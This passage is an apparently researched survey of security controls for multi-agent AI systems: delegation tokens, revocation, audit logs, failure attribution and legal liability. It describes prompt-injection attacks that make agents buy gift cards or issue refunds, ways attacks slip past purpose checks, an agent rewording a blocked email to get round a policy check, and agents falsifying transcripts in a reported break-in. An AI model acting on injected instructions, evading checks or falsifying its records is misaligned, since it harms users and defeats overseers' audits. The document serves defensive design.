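OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to use your account" buttons, handles delegation through token exchange. The user approves, and an authorisation server gives the orchestrator a token. To bring in a sub-agent, the orchestrator exchanges that token at the server for one the sub-agent can use. The standard allows the new token to record the original chain, although Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, writes that it has no such record. As Muruaga explains, nested fields can list every party that has acted and restrict who may act for whom.

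A list of names does not reduce anyone's authority. Only the server can narrow the authority a token grants, and the standard has no rule for computing the overlap in authority at each step. Agents from two companies also need servers that already trust each other.

Capability tokens let the holder narrow the authority they grant before passing it on. One kind is the macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. A service issues a token and seals it with a secret key. The orchestrator adds a line such as "spend at most $300", uses the old seal to compute a new one that covers the longer text, and passes on only the new version. The sub-agent can add more restrictions but cannot remove this one, because it never receives the earlier seal. Neither agent has to contact the issuer to add a restriction. However, a service needs the original secret key to check the token, and Prakash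 points out that any service holding that key could also forge tokens.

Prakash's protocol, AIP, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can verify a token without being able to create one. The user signs an opening block that sets the permissions, budget, maximum depth and expiry. Each agent then adds a signed block that names the next agent, states the purpose and narrows the permissions. If any block widens them, verification fails. (The O'Reilly article, which recommends trying tokens of this kind, is by a developer of AIP.)

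In Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, each token covers one action on one resource. A delegated token covers the same action and resource, cannot last longer or be used more times than the original, and must allow fewer further delegations. An orchestrator therefore narrows a sub-agent's authority mainly by choosing which tokens to pass on. In the example banking policy, a token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds.

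A signed delegation credential is mainly meant to show who is acting for whom. Tobin South and colleagues proposed one in 2025. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes the proposal as adding an agent-delegation token to OAuth, which lets companies keep their existing identity systems.

*SentinelAgent* (2026) gives a fuller list of what such a credential can contain: the sender, the recipient, the permitted actions, the stated purpose, the policies that apply, an expiry time and a signature. Each credential also includes a hash, a short code computed from the previous credential that would no longer match if anyone altered it. The first sender must be a human, so a service can follow the chain back to a person.

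Ibrahim and Li object that nobody can change a token's contents after it is issued. They instead keep delegations in a live database of relationships. For example, Bob is allowed to view a folder in the engineering department's area. When he delegates to an agent for one hour, the system opens a session for the agent in that area. When the agent asks for the folder, the software grants access only if it finds both an unbroken path of delegation from someone allowed to view the folder and a live session in the right area.

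The agents in the middle of the path need no session in that area, so O'Reilly's bookkeeper could pass on authority that it cannot use itself. The drawback is that this design does not compute a smaller scope at every step. Policy designers have to define what counts as narrower in their own field.

Ibrahim and Li's six types of delegation include full delegation, which has no limits; scoped delegation, which covers part of what the user may do; conditional delegation, which depends on circumstances such as the agent's location; and temporal delegation, which depends on the time. Another type, depth-bounded delegation, limits how many times authority can be passed from one agent to the next. With a bound of zero, the first agent must do the work itself. With a bound of one, it may delegate to a sub-agent, which cannot delegate further.

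Group delegation takes effect only if enough people agree, for example two directors out of three. The database does not count their approvals, so a separate trusted check has to count them before the system records the delegation.

Tripathi and colleagues combine two agents' entire policies when one agent calls the other. Software applies the stricter of the two security profiles, allows only the tools and memory that both agents may use, and takes the smaller budget. It also requires human approval if either policy does, so an orchestrator cannot avoid an approval rule by delegating the action to an agent without one. They prove that the combined policy is the least restrictive one that satisfies both agents' rules.

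### Tests and costs

Several of these systems have faced attacks from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, public test suites that plant malicious instructions in material an agent reads.

| System | Test | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP (Prakash) | 600 attacks of six kinds | Rejected all 600 | 340–380 bytes per delegation, and 2.35 milliseconds (0.086% of the total time) in a run with several agents |
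| AgentCap (Suresh and Gao) | 949 AgentDojo cases | Successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to 0% with GPT-5.4 | 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks completed |
| Bounded Agents (Muruaga) | 609 AgentDojo cases, with the malicious act forced on the agent | Data theft fell from 75–100% to 0%, destruction from 38.6% to 4.0%, manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1% | 8.6 points fewer tasks completed with simulated human approval, 13.9 without |
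| Relational policies (Ibrahim and Li) | Proofs and speed tests, no attacks | Every access an agent gets traces back to a person who has it | Median check under 7 milliseconds with about 786,000 relationships |
| Policy algebra (Tripathi and colleagues) | 842 unsafe events in a workload of their own | Stopped or restricted 94.8%, against 67.1% for ordinary role checks and tool lists | 86.9% of tasks completed, against 90.7%, and a median check of 71 milliseconds, against 38 |

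The attackers in these tests differ too much for a ranking. Suresh and Gao's attacker controls text that the agent reads, including messages from other agents, which may or may not mislead the model. Muruaga's attacker can take over one agent completely. To simulate this, the test software inserted the malicious action after the agent's first legitimate one, regardless of what the model would have done. Both papers assume that the attacker cannot reach the gateway, the policy software or the signing keys.

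On InjecAgent, AgentCap let through 8.6% of attacks with GPT-4o, and Muruaga's system let through 29.2%. But without any defence, only 23.2% of the attacks worked on GPT-4o, compared with 100% in Muruaga's test. Relative to those baselines, AgentCap let through 37% of the successful attacks and Muruaga's system let through 29%.

The policy algebra's 94.8% also includes events it did not refuse. Of the 798 events it caught, it refused 619, sent 121 to a person for approval and redirected 58 towards saving some usable work before the budget ran out. Some of those 121 might have gone ahead, given how often reviewers approve bad requests.

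Most of these attacks were on single agents, and there is less evidence about delegation. Suresh and Gao's system refused all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Muruaga's system gave the expected answer in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps. In Tripathi and colleagues' tests, the ordinary checks let a delegation weaken the security profile in 31 of 188 cases, while the policy algebra never did. These results suggest that the software follows its rules, but the people who designed the rules also wrote the tests. Suresh and Gao leave for future work delegation between agents run by different organisations, where shared infrastructure is hardest to arrange.

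Checking a chain takes little time compared with running a language model. The bigger problem is that the checks block some legitimate work, and a company will be tempted to loosen the rules to recover it. But when Muruaga removed just one forbidden pair of actions from the list, successful data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%.

### Ending authority down a chain

Expiry is the simplest way to end authority, because nobody has to send a message. A sub-agent's token should never outlast the token it was derived from, and AgentCap enforces this. Revocation, which ends authority early, is harder because notice has to reach every service that might accept the revoked token.

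*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares three ways to make revocation take effect. Tokens can expire after about five minutes, so an agent has to keep renewing them and can't do so once someone has revoked its authority. A service can instead check every earlier token in the chain each time, which takes longer as the chain grows. Alternatively, the issuer can publish a compact cryptographic summary of the valid tokens for services to check against. AgentCap checks every step of the chain and never relies on an earlier result.

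With five-minute tokens, an agent might continue for almost five minutes after the user has changed her mind. By comparison, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. However, OpenAI was describing its own jobs, and a chain that crosses several companies has no central system. If a halt took the full 35 seconds, a sub-agent making a $10 purchase every second would spend its entire $300 budget before it was stopped, so only the budget would limit the loss.

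*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a revocation delay for a payment agent that an attacker had taken over in a delegation chain three levels deep. Agents carried out further operations while the revocation was still spreading across the network. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the maximum authority a delegation grants from the part an agent can use at a given moment, so a system could restrict a sub-agent as soon as something upstream looks wrong, before anybody formally revokes its token.

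AgentCap does something similar with a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% after each refusal or suspicious result. After the second, the score is 0.39 and the agent can no longer change anything. After the third, it is 0.27 and the software isolates the agent. The example banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for a payment, and after one incident an agent needs 79 normal results to regain that score. An attacker who can provoke a single refusal could therefore stop an honest agent from paying bills.

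An agent may also have several delegators. *VERA* (2026) gives the example of a task agent that works for both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. If the billing agent withdraws its permission, the task agent should lose only the authority that depended on that permission. Shutting the task agent down would interrupt legitimate scheduling work, but leaving its authority unchanged might let it continue billing.

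Software, not the language model, should keep track of an agent's current permissions. *ResidualAuth* (2026) tested whether models could judge what they were allowed to do after their permissions changed. When the loss of one permission also cancelled others that depended on it, Qwen3.6 got 19 of 32 test pairs right from its own running notes and 30 with an exact ledger. When a permission expired, it got 14 right from its notes and all 32 with the ledger. Gemma 4 did equally well with notes and ledger in one of the tests, but a company has little reason to risk relying on a model's notes.

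### Work already in progress

Revoking every token may not stop work already under way. Suppose the sub-agent has reserved a hotel room and put the payment in a queue. The user cancels, the orchestrator confirms, software revokes the token and the sub-agent's program ends. The queue has already accepted the payment, so another machine may still process it. Zhu and Wang (2026) use a similar case in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* to show that none of these steps proves the authority has ended. Under MCP and A2A, two common protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, cancellation is a request that the other side will try to honour.

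Zhu and Wang's solution first ends the authority in a central record, which prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under it. Each service then sets up a fence, a point after which it refuses any act that depends on the old authority, and reports what it accepted before then. A coordinator also checks that no message is still travelling between services. If a service can't answer, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success.

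In a small test suite with no real outside services, a late action went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one run that ended the authority centrally but had no fence. The fence blocked it in the runs that had one. However, a fence would need the hotel's cooperation to work, and it cannot reverse a payment that has already gone through.

Bucci and Lu note that some overlap is unavoidable because a user may revoke authority while an agent is using it. They recommend deciding beforehand whether the agent may finish acts already under way and how to record the outcome. In the hotel example, finishing the booking might be better than stopping after the money has been paid but before the room is reserved.

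### Permitted acts that serve the wrong purpose

Suppose the user wanted a conference ticket, but the sub-agent follows instructions on a malicious website and buys $300 of gift cards instead. Its role includes spending, the amount is within its budget, and its authority leads back to the user through an unbroken chain. Attenuation has worked as intended but has not prevented the loss.

In Muruaga's tests, 60.4% of the 510 InjecAgent attacks that tried to do direct harm got through, because each needed only one act and the agent had permission for it. Muruaga also compares each act with the task the user declared at the start, but only by general type. In the AgentDojo tests, 18 attacks got past all the checks, and 12 of them created a calendar event during a task that allowed the same general type of change. An attacker can also read a document in one session and send it in another, because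 the list of forbidden pairs applies only within a single session.

AgentCap requires the agent to declare a purpose for each act, but the model supplies that declaration, so a manipulated model may give a false one. Suresh and Gao offer more protection by tracing where important details came from. If the recipient of a payment appears only in a document the agent read, and not in the user's instructions or another trusted source, the gateway refuses to pay. This would stop the transfer to the attacker's account, but not the gift card purchase if the user had named a shop that sells both gift cards and tickets. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o used details that the policy writers had forgotten to protect.

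Narrowing the user's grant of authority would help more here than improving the check. If she authorised only one ticket from one seller, the gift cards would fall outside the sub-agent's authority, and the gateway could refuse them. But she delegated the trip partly to avoid specifying every purchase, and the more she leaves to the agents, the more wrong purchases her grant will permit.

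## Recording actions and tracing a failure to its source

When the user sees $300 of gift cards on her bank statement, she will want to know how a request for a conference ticket led to that purchase. The purchase was within every limit set on the agents, so the limits don't explain it. Someone has to work out what happened from the records that the agents and the services around them left. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that nobody can hold a system of agents accountable unless its records make it possible to reconstruct what happened.

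### What a record should contain

A record of the purchase might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What a reader could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The user's account reference | Whose money and authority the agents were using |
| Sending agent | The orchestrator's identifier | Who passed on the task |
| Receiving agent | The sub-agent's identifier | Which agent made the purchase |
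| Task | Buy one conference ticket | That gift cards were the wrong thing to buy |
| Scope in force | Spending up to $300, no mail or calendar | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 12 of the rules, no approval required | Whether any check took place, and against which rules |
| Result | $300 paid to a gift card seller, with the order number | Whether the purchase went through |
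| Time | When the request, the decision and the payment happened | Whether the authority had already expired |

Without the task, this would look like an ordinary purchase. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a fact missing from all the relevant records, nobody can tell from those records whether an agent broke the rule, however many other events they cover. For example, if the company requires approval for purchases from new sellers but its log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether buying the gift cards broke that rule.

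The log should include failed attempts too. In an example from the same paper, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. Someone reading a log of only the final email couldn't tell that the agent may have been looking for a way around the check.

A record detailed enough to repeat a decision may still not show whether the decision was sensible. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes a payment that a fraud model scores at 0.72, just below the 0.75 threshold for human review. If the payment proves fraudulent, investigators need to know whether the model scored it badly or someone set the threshold too high for that kind of payment. Solozobov would therefore also record the model version, the data it had, the threshold and any human override. For the sub-agent, the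 data would include the text of the malicious website, which contained the instruction to buy gift cards.

Solozobov sorts these details into six groups. By his analysis, a system of fixed rules can fill five of them automatically, while a system of agents can't completely fill any, because its decisions and evidence are scattered across agents and companies. The comparison is theoretical, and some real systems may do better.

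### Identifying the agent

To trace a gift card purchase to the agent that made it, a company would need an identifier that names the agent's owner, its version (the model, instructions and tools) and the particular run. A label such as "purchasing agent" is not enough, because the company may run fifty copies at once, each for less than a minute, and switch them to a new model the next week. An engineer can use the run number to find the copy that made the purchase, and the version to find other copies that may have the same fault. The company has to keep these details after the program has ended.

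An identifier in a message proves little, because any program could write the same text. The software that runs the agent can prove the identifier is genuine by signing the record with a secret key. But if fifty copies of an agent share one key, the signature shows only that one of them acted, as with a shared service account. Delegation tokens that already carry signed names can supply part of the evidence.

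### Protecting the record

Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. The second level is an append-only log, which prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. The third is a hash-chained log, in which each entry also contains a hash of the one before, so changing a recorded amount from $300 to $30 would break the link to the next entry. At the highest level, the system signs its entries, and an outsider can check them without trusting the system.

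Even the higher levels leave gaps. Someone who controls an entire hash-chained log can change one entry and recompute all the hashes that follow. Signatures stop a forger who lacks the key, but the company that runs the agents usually has it. Someone can also remove the last few entries without invalidating the remaining hashes or signatures.

An independent copy helps with all of these. If the company sends its latest hash every minute to an outside party, who doesn't need to see the entries, it can't later rewrite older entries without contradicting the hashes that party holds. Other businesses also keep their own records. The gift card seller has the order and the bank has the payment, so the company would have trouble denying either. When one company's agent hands work to another's, each side can sign for what it sent or received, and a handoff missing from one log should then appear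 in the other.

The system needs to sign log entries as it creates them. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added later cannot show that nobody changed the entry before then. Even a signature made on time does not show that the entry was true when the system wrote it.

### Measuring how much of the trail survives

Every action has a responsibility chain, which runs from whoever carried it out back to the principal who started the task. For the gift cards, it consists of the sub-agent, the orchestrator and the user. Nian and colleagues define attribution completeness as the share of relevant actions whose whole chain an auditor can recover from the records:

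attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

If the auditor can fully trace 850 of 1,000 actions, completeness is 0.85. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties the auditor can recover, counting back from the agent that acted and stopping at the first gap. Suppose all 1,000 chains have three parties, and in the 150 incomplete cases the auditor can identify only the sub-agent from the records. The depth is (850 × 3 + 150 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 2.7. If the auditor could also identify the orchestrator in those cases, the depth would rise to 2.85, but completeness would stay at 0.85.

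Neither number is enough to judge a system. One with six parties in every chain could lose half of each chain and still have a depth of 3. Completeness counts every action equally, so a score of 0.85 could mean that the auditor can trace every calendar lookup and none of the payments.

Small gaps add up over a long chain. If a task passes through five handoffs, and the system records each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, the share of chains that stay whole is

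0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. To keep 98% of the chains whole, the system would have to record each handoff about 99.6% of the time. In practice, the gaps are unlikely to be independent. If one faulty server loses all five records for the same 2% of tasks, 98% of chains survive. If one supplier keeps no records, every chain that runs through it is broken, however careful the other companies are.

*Auditable Agents* draws its evidence from three tools that members of the group built, and it does not measure completeness or depth. One of the three scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security weaknesses, 64% of them in tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues treat these weaknesses as a sign that the projects would be hard to audit. That inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

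Another tool, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. However, Aegis reliably records only the agent that made the call and its session, so much of the delegation that led to the call may be missing. In the gift card case, the record might name the sub-agent but contain little about who gave it the task.

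The third tool works when the logs are gone. It slightly biases each agent's choice of words so that someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. With teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. After the researchers removed every agent identifier, it named the correct agent 21.5–24.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Accuracy this low would be a weak basis for blaming anyone, and the tool can't reveal who gave an agent its instructions.

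### Who acted and what went wrong

Even a complete chain may not explain a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call did the harm, but the agent had already made the bad decision by then.

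Researchers call the search for that earlier mistake "failure attribution." They usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the task succeed. In the gift card case, the decisive error might be the sub-agent's decision to follow the website's instructions, or an earlier message in which the orchestrator left out the ticket seller's name.

Finding the decisive error tells engineers what to repair but doesn't settle who should answer for the loss.

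### Finding the error by reading the log

Reading a long log by hand is slow, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. The standard test is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 184 logs of failed tasks, 126 from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system. Human experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step for each log. The hand-built system's logs average 51.6 steps, compared with 8.7 for the generated teams' logs.

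Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a model to find the error in a log: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time, and repeatedly deciding which half of the log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible for the failure and about 14% for naming the step.

Newer models do better with the same methods. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran all three methods with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and compared them with its own.

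| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 60.3% | 17.4% |
| One step at a time | 45.1% | 28.8% |
| Repeated halving | 41.3% | 7.1% |
| CoLFA | 64.7% | 44.6% |

Reading the whole log seems to help a model identify which agent went wrong, while reading step by step helps it find the step where the error occurred. CoLFA is designed to keep both advantages. It starts from the final answer and traces handoffs and repeated details, such as an unusual number, back through the log. It then gives the model those steps in detail and a short overview of the rest.

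*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores on the full Who&When benchmark. Its software uses a model to map which steps used information from earlier ones, list the suspicious steps and trace the effects of each. The model then chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the task succeed. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives separate results for the two halves of the benchmark.

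| Method and model | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Who&When, all | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, all | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Adaptive influence graphs, Opus-5 | Who&When, generated teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Adaptive influence graphs, Opus-5 | Who&When, hand-built system | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA, 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

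The best method therefore names the wrong step almost half the time, and accuracy is much lower on long logs, where people need the most help. The scores are only roughly comparable. CoLFA received the correct answer to each Who&When task, which makes it easier to see where a log went wrong, but the influence-graph method did not. Scores also depend on the model used. The influence-graph comparison lists CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, as naming the right agent in 72.4% of the hand-built system's logs. When Luo and colleagues reran it with two other models, it scored 55–57%.

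Scores are much higher on errors that researchers plant themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 such failures. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error and kept only the cases in which the task then failed, so they knew the cause (*ReCast*, 2026). On 300 of these failures, Deng and colleagues identified the faulty step 80.3% of the time. Duan, Li and colleagues got 90.9% on 6,257 of them, using a small program that compares words and word fragments and was trained on other failures from the same collection (*RecordRoute*, 2026).

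On 218 failures that arose naturally, the same approach found only 27.1% of the steps. Part of the drop is because natural failures are longer. The planted ones have about six records each, and a random guess is right 31% of the time, compared with 9% for the natural ones. Duan and colleagues also had far fewer natural failures to train on. But the program did poorly even on planted errors when they came from agent software it had never seen. It got 49.0% right overall, slightly less than the 49.4% it would have got by always choosing the last step. A company therefore can't assume that a score of 90% will carry over to its own agents.

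Which step caused a failure is partly a matter of judgement. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.91 for customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming tasks averaging 120. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled cases that allows for several reasonable explanations of one failure. Some answers marked wrong in Who&When may therefore be defensible.

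For now, these methods are more useful for helping an engineer find where to look than for assigning blame. On another set of 126 natural failures, Duan and colleagues' method ranked the labelled step first 37.5% of the time and in the top three 77.8% of the time. Each log has about nine steps, so checking the top three saves some reading, but the first choice is wrong too often to justify charging another company for the failure.

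### Changing a step and running the task again

A model that reads a log can only estimate what would have happened if a step had gone differently, even in some methods with a final check labelled "counterfactual". The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) improved on earlier step scores by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points on the two halves of Who&When, but it prompts a model to judge whether a repair would have worked and never tries the repair.

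*CausalFlow* (2026) tests whether a step caused a failure by replaying the task. The software keeps everything before that step, replaces the step with a corrected version and reruns the rest. If the task now succeeds, the step counts as a cause. To test the website's role in the gift card purchase, an engineer could remove the hidden instruction from the page and let the sub-agent continue from there.

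Randomness makes the result hard to read. A language model may act differently each time it runs, and Shah notes that hosted models can vary even on settings meant to remove randomness. Suppose the sub-agent falls for the hidden instruction 60% of the time. If the engineer changes something irrelevant, such as the font on the page, and runs the task once, there is still a 40% chance that the sub-agent will buy the ticket and the font will look like the cause. CausalFlow tries several corrections and counts the step as a cause if any of them works. With five tries, the chance of wrongly blaming the font would be

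1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

The engineer needs to run both the original and the changed version many times and compare how often each one fails.

Even that isn't enough to find the decisive step, because rerunning a task from an early step also gives every later step another chance to go right. A harmless early step may therefore appear to matter. Shah chooses the latest step from which rerunning the task still makes a clear difference, because after that point the agent is committed to the bad outcome.

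This rule can give a different answer from Who&When, which defines the source of a failure as the earliest decisive error. Suppose the purchase would not have happened if either the orchestrator had named the ticket seller or the sub-agent had ignored the website. The source is then the orchestrator under Who&When's definition and the sub-agent under Shah's rule. If the two agents have different owners, the choice of method decides which company looks responsible, so the companies should agree on a method before anything goes wrong.

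Blame is harder to assign when errors interact. In the same example, the failure needed both mistakes, so correcting either one prevents it and each appears to be the whole cause. Adding up their effects would assign about 200% of the blame. Shah also provides a method that tries many combinations of steps and divides the blame using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. In an artificial case with two equally necessary errors, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and assigned about zero to an irrelevant third step. Shah tested the software only on artificial cases like this one, where the answer was known.

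The opposite problem arises when either mistake alone would have caused the failure. If two websites had both carried the instruction, removing it from one would not prevent the failure, so testing one step at a time would wrongly suggest that neither website was a cause.

Replay also depends on restoring the exact state of the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states from a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script in place of an AI model, so nothing else should have varied. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers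 saved and restored it too, all 24 matched the original.

Every run had the same final score, so anyone who checked only the score would have missed the mismatch. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to replay the unchanged task first and report how closely the replay matches the original run. None of the earlier replay studies they reviewed reported this.

Some situations can't be restored. The malicious website may have changed or disappeared, and rerunning the agent with real tools could buy another $300 of gift cards. Shah uses simulated tools for this reason. A realistic simulation needs a copy of everything the tools returned the first time, but a log of all this is expensive to store and full of private information.

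### Privacy, cost and false records

A complete log of the office assistant's work would contain the confidential report that the email agent should never have opened. Anyone investigating the leak would also see the report, and anyone who stole the log would get every document the agents had read. Nian and colleagues reply that companies can record only what their rules require, remove or encrypt sensitive details, and store hashes in place of full documents. An investigator with permission to see the report can use its hash to confirm that the agent opened that file, while other readers of the log learn nothing about its contents.

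Someone could recover a hashed four-digit code by hashing all 10,000 possibilities, unless the company mixes in a secret random value first. Hashes are also useless for replay, because the agent has to read the original document again. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with laws such as Europe's GDPR, which require companies to limit the personal data they keep. They also say they have not established which privacy methods preserve enough evidence for an audit. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the short record for years and the full contents for a few weeks, under stricter access. Investigators could then trace a failure that nobody noticed for months, but they would have trouble explaining it without the full contents.

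The delay from writing records seems manageable. Aegis's 8.3 milliseconds is small beside the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to respond. Analysing the records can take far more computation, depending on the method. On LongRCA, judging one step at a time with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used an average of 950,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per failure and found 7.6% of the errors, while CoLFA used 22,400 and found 21.8%.

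Solozobov describes a tiered approach that saves storage by keeping a light record of some decisions and fuller records of others. Companies that use several agents should choose which tasks to record in full, and every agent in the chain should record those same tasks. If five agents each independently chose a random tenth of their work to record in full, the chance of having all five full records for a given task would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

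The most serious objection is that an agent may falsify the record of its own actions, as agents did with transcripts in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The best reply is to have the gateway that carries out the agent's requests keep the record instead. The gateway can record what the agent asked for and what happened, and sign the entry before the agent can change it. The agent should have no access to the log or the signing key.

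A gateway can't record why the agent acted. If the sub-agent reports that it bought gift cards because the conference had sold out, this should be logged as the agent's own explanation, and an investigator should check it against the web pages the agent had read. The gateway also can't record actions that bypass it. Nian and colleagues note that a missing entry may mean that a step never happened or that it wasn't recorded, and they suggest marking the start and end of each stage so that gaps are visible.

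None of this stops a dishonest owner, who may control the gateway as well as the agent. The main protection is records kept by outside parties, which exist only for some acts. A purchase leaves records with the seller and the bank, but when the email agent opens a confidential file on the company's own drive, the company's log may be the only evidence.

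## Deciding who is legally responsible for an agent's acts

To get compensation, someone injured by an AI agent needs a legal claim against a person or a company, because the agent can't pay damages or appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *Agentic AI Part II*. Records showing exactly what the agent did may not be enough.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's refund agent whether she can return a $900 laptop, and the agent promises her a full refund. The shop had instructed it to promise no more than $200 without a manager's approval, but software that blocks larger payments may not stop the agent from promising them. She sends the laptop back, and the manager refuses to pay. Now suppose the agent also emails her bank details to a stranger, who takes $30,000 from her account.

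A lawyer would ask whether there was a contract, whether the shop authorised the act, whether anyone was careless, whether the software was defective, whether a statute imposed a duty, and whether anyone can pay. The answers differ between countries. Most of those below come from US law, some from EU law, and one from Canadian law.

### Contracts made by software

The shop can't escape a contract just because no employee took part. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes Connecticut's version, under which two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms or knew what the agents did. The Act also covers a program that deals with a human, as the refund agent does.

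The Act's protection against mistakes mostly helps individuals. A customer who orders ten laptops instead of one by mistake can cancel if the shop's software gave her no chance to correct the error, provided she reports it promptly and returns the laptops unused. The shop has no such right when its own software makes the mistake, and would have to rely on general contract law.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) deals with such mistakes more directly. It is a template from the United Nations trade law commission and has legal force only where a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone does not change this. The shop may still have a claim against the company that supplied the software, but the Model Law leaves that claim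 to other rules.

An exception in Article 8, which is optional, prevents the customer from relying on the agent's action if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and she knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. She has no reason to suspect a mistake if the agent promises $900 for a $900 laptop, but she does if it promises $9,000. Even then, the shop would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected such an error, which is hard to argue because language models are well known for making things up.

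The best-known dispute over a chatbot's promise was not decided under contract law. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

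In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, that it had been careless, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

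The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows that a customer may not need to prove a contract or establish a chatbot's legal status to hold a company responsible for what the chatbot says.

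The choice of claim can change how much the customer recovers. Damages for negligent misrepresentation normally put her back where she was before the promise, so if the shop returns the laptop, she may recover only the postage. A contract claim could get her the $900.

### Whether the shop authorised the promise

The shop might respond to the contract claim by arguing that the agent had no authority to promise $900. US courts often assess such arguments using the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which one agrees to act on the other's behalf and under the other's control.

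An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. According to Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, the Restatement's official commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them that cannot act as principals or agents, at least "at present". A court can still apply the same tests by analogy, though some fit software better than others.

An agent has actual authority to do something when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. The refund agent had a clear instruction not to promise $900, so it had no actual authority to do so. Actual authority is harder to determine when the instruction is vague. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, without naming the platform or the kinds of deal it may make. The law expects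 a human agent to interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes to ask what the principal meant. Nobody can yet reliably establish what an AI agent believes, so a court would do better to ask how a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood the instruction.

Apparent authority depends instead on whether the customer reasonably believes that the agent has authority and whether her belief is traceable to something the shop said or did. The Restatement applies this rule to an "agent or other actor", which makes it easier to extend to software. The shop put the agent on its website to discuss refunds and didn't disclose the $200 limit, so she has a strong argument that the promise binds the shop. The shop could have protected itself by displaying the limit beside the chat window.

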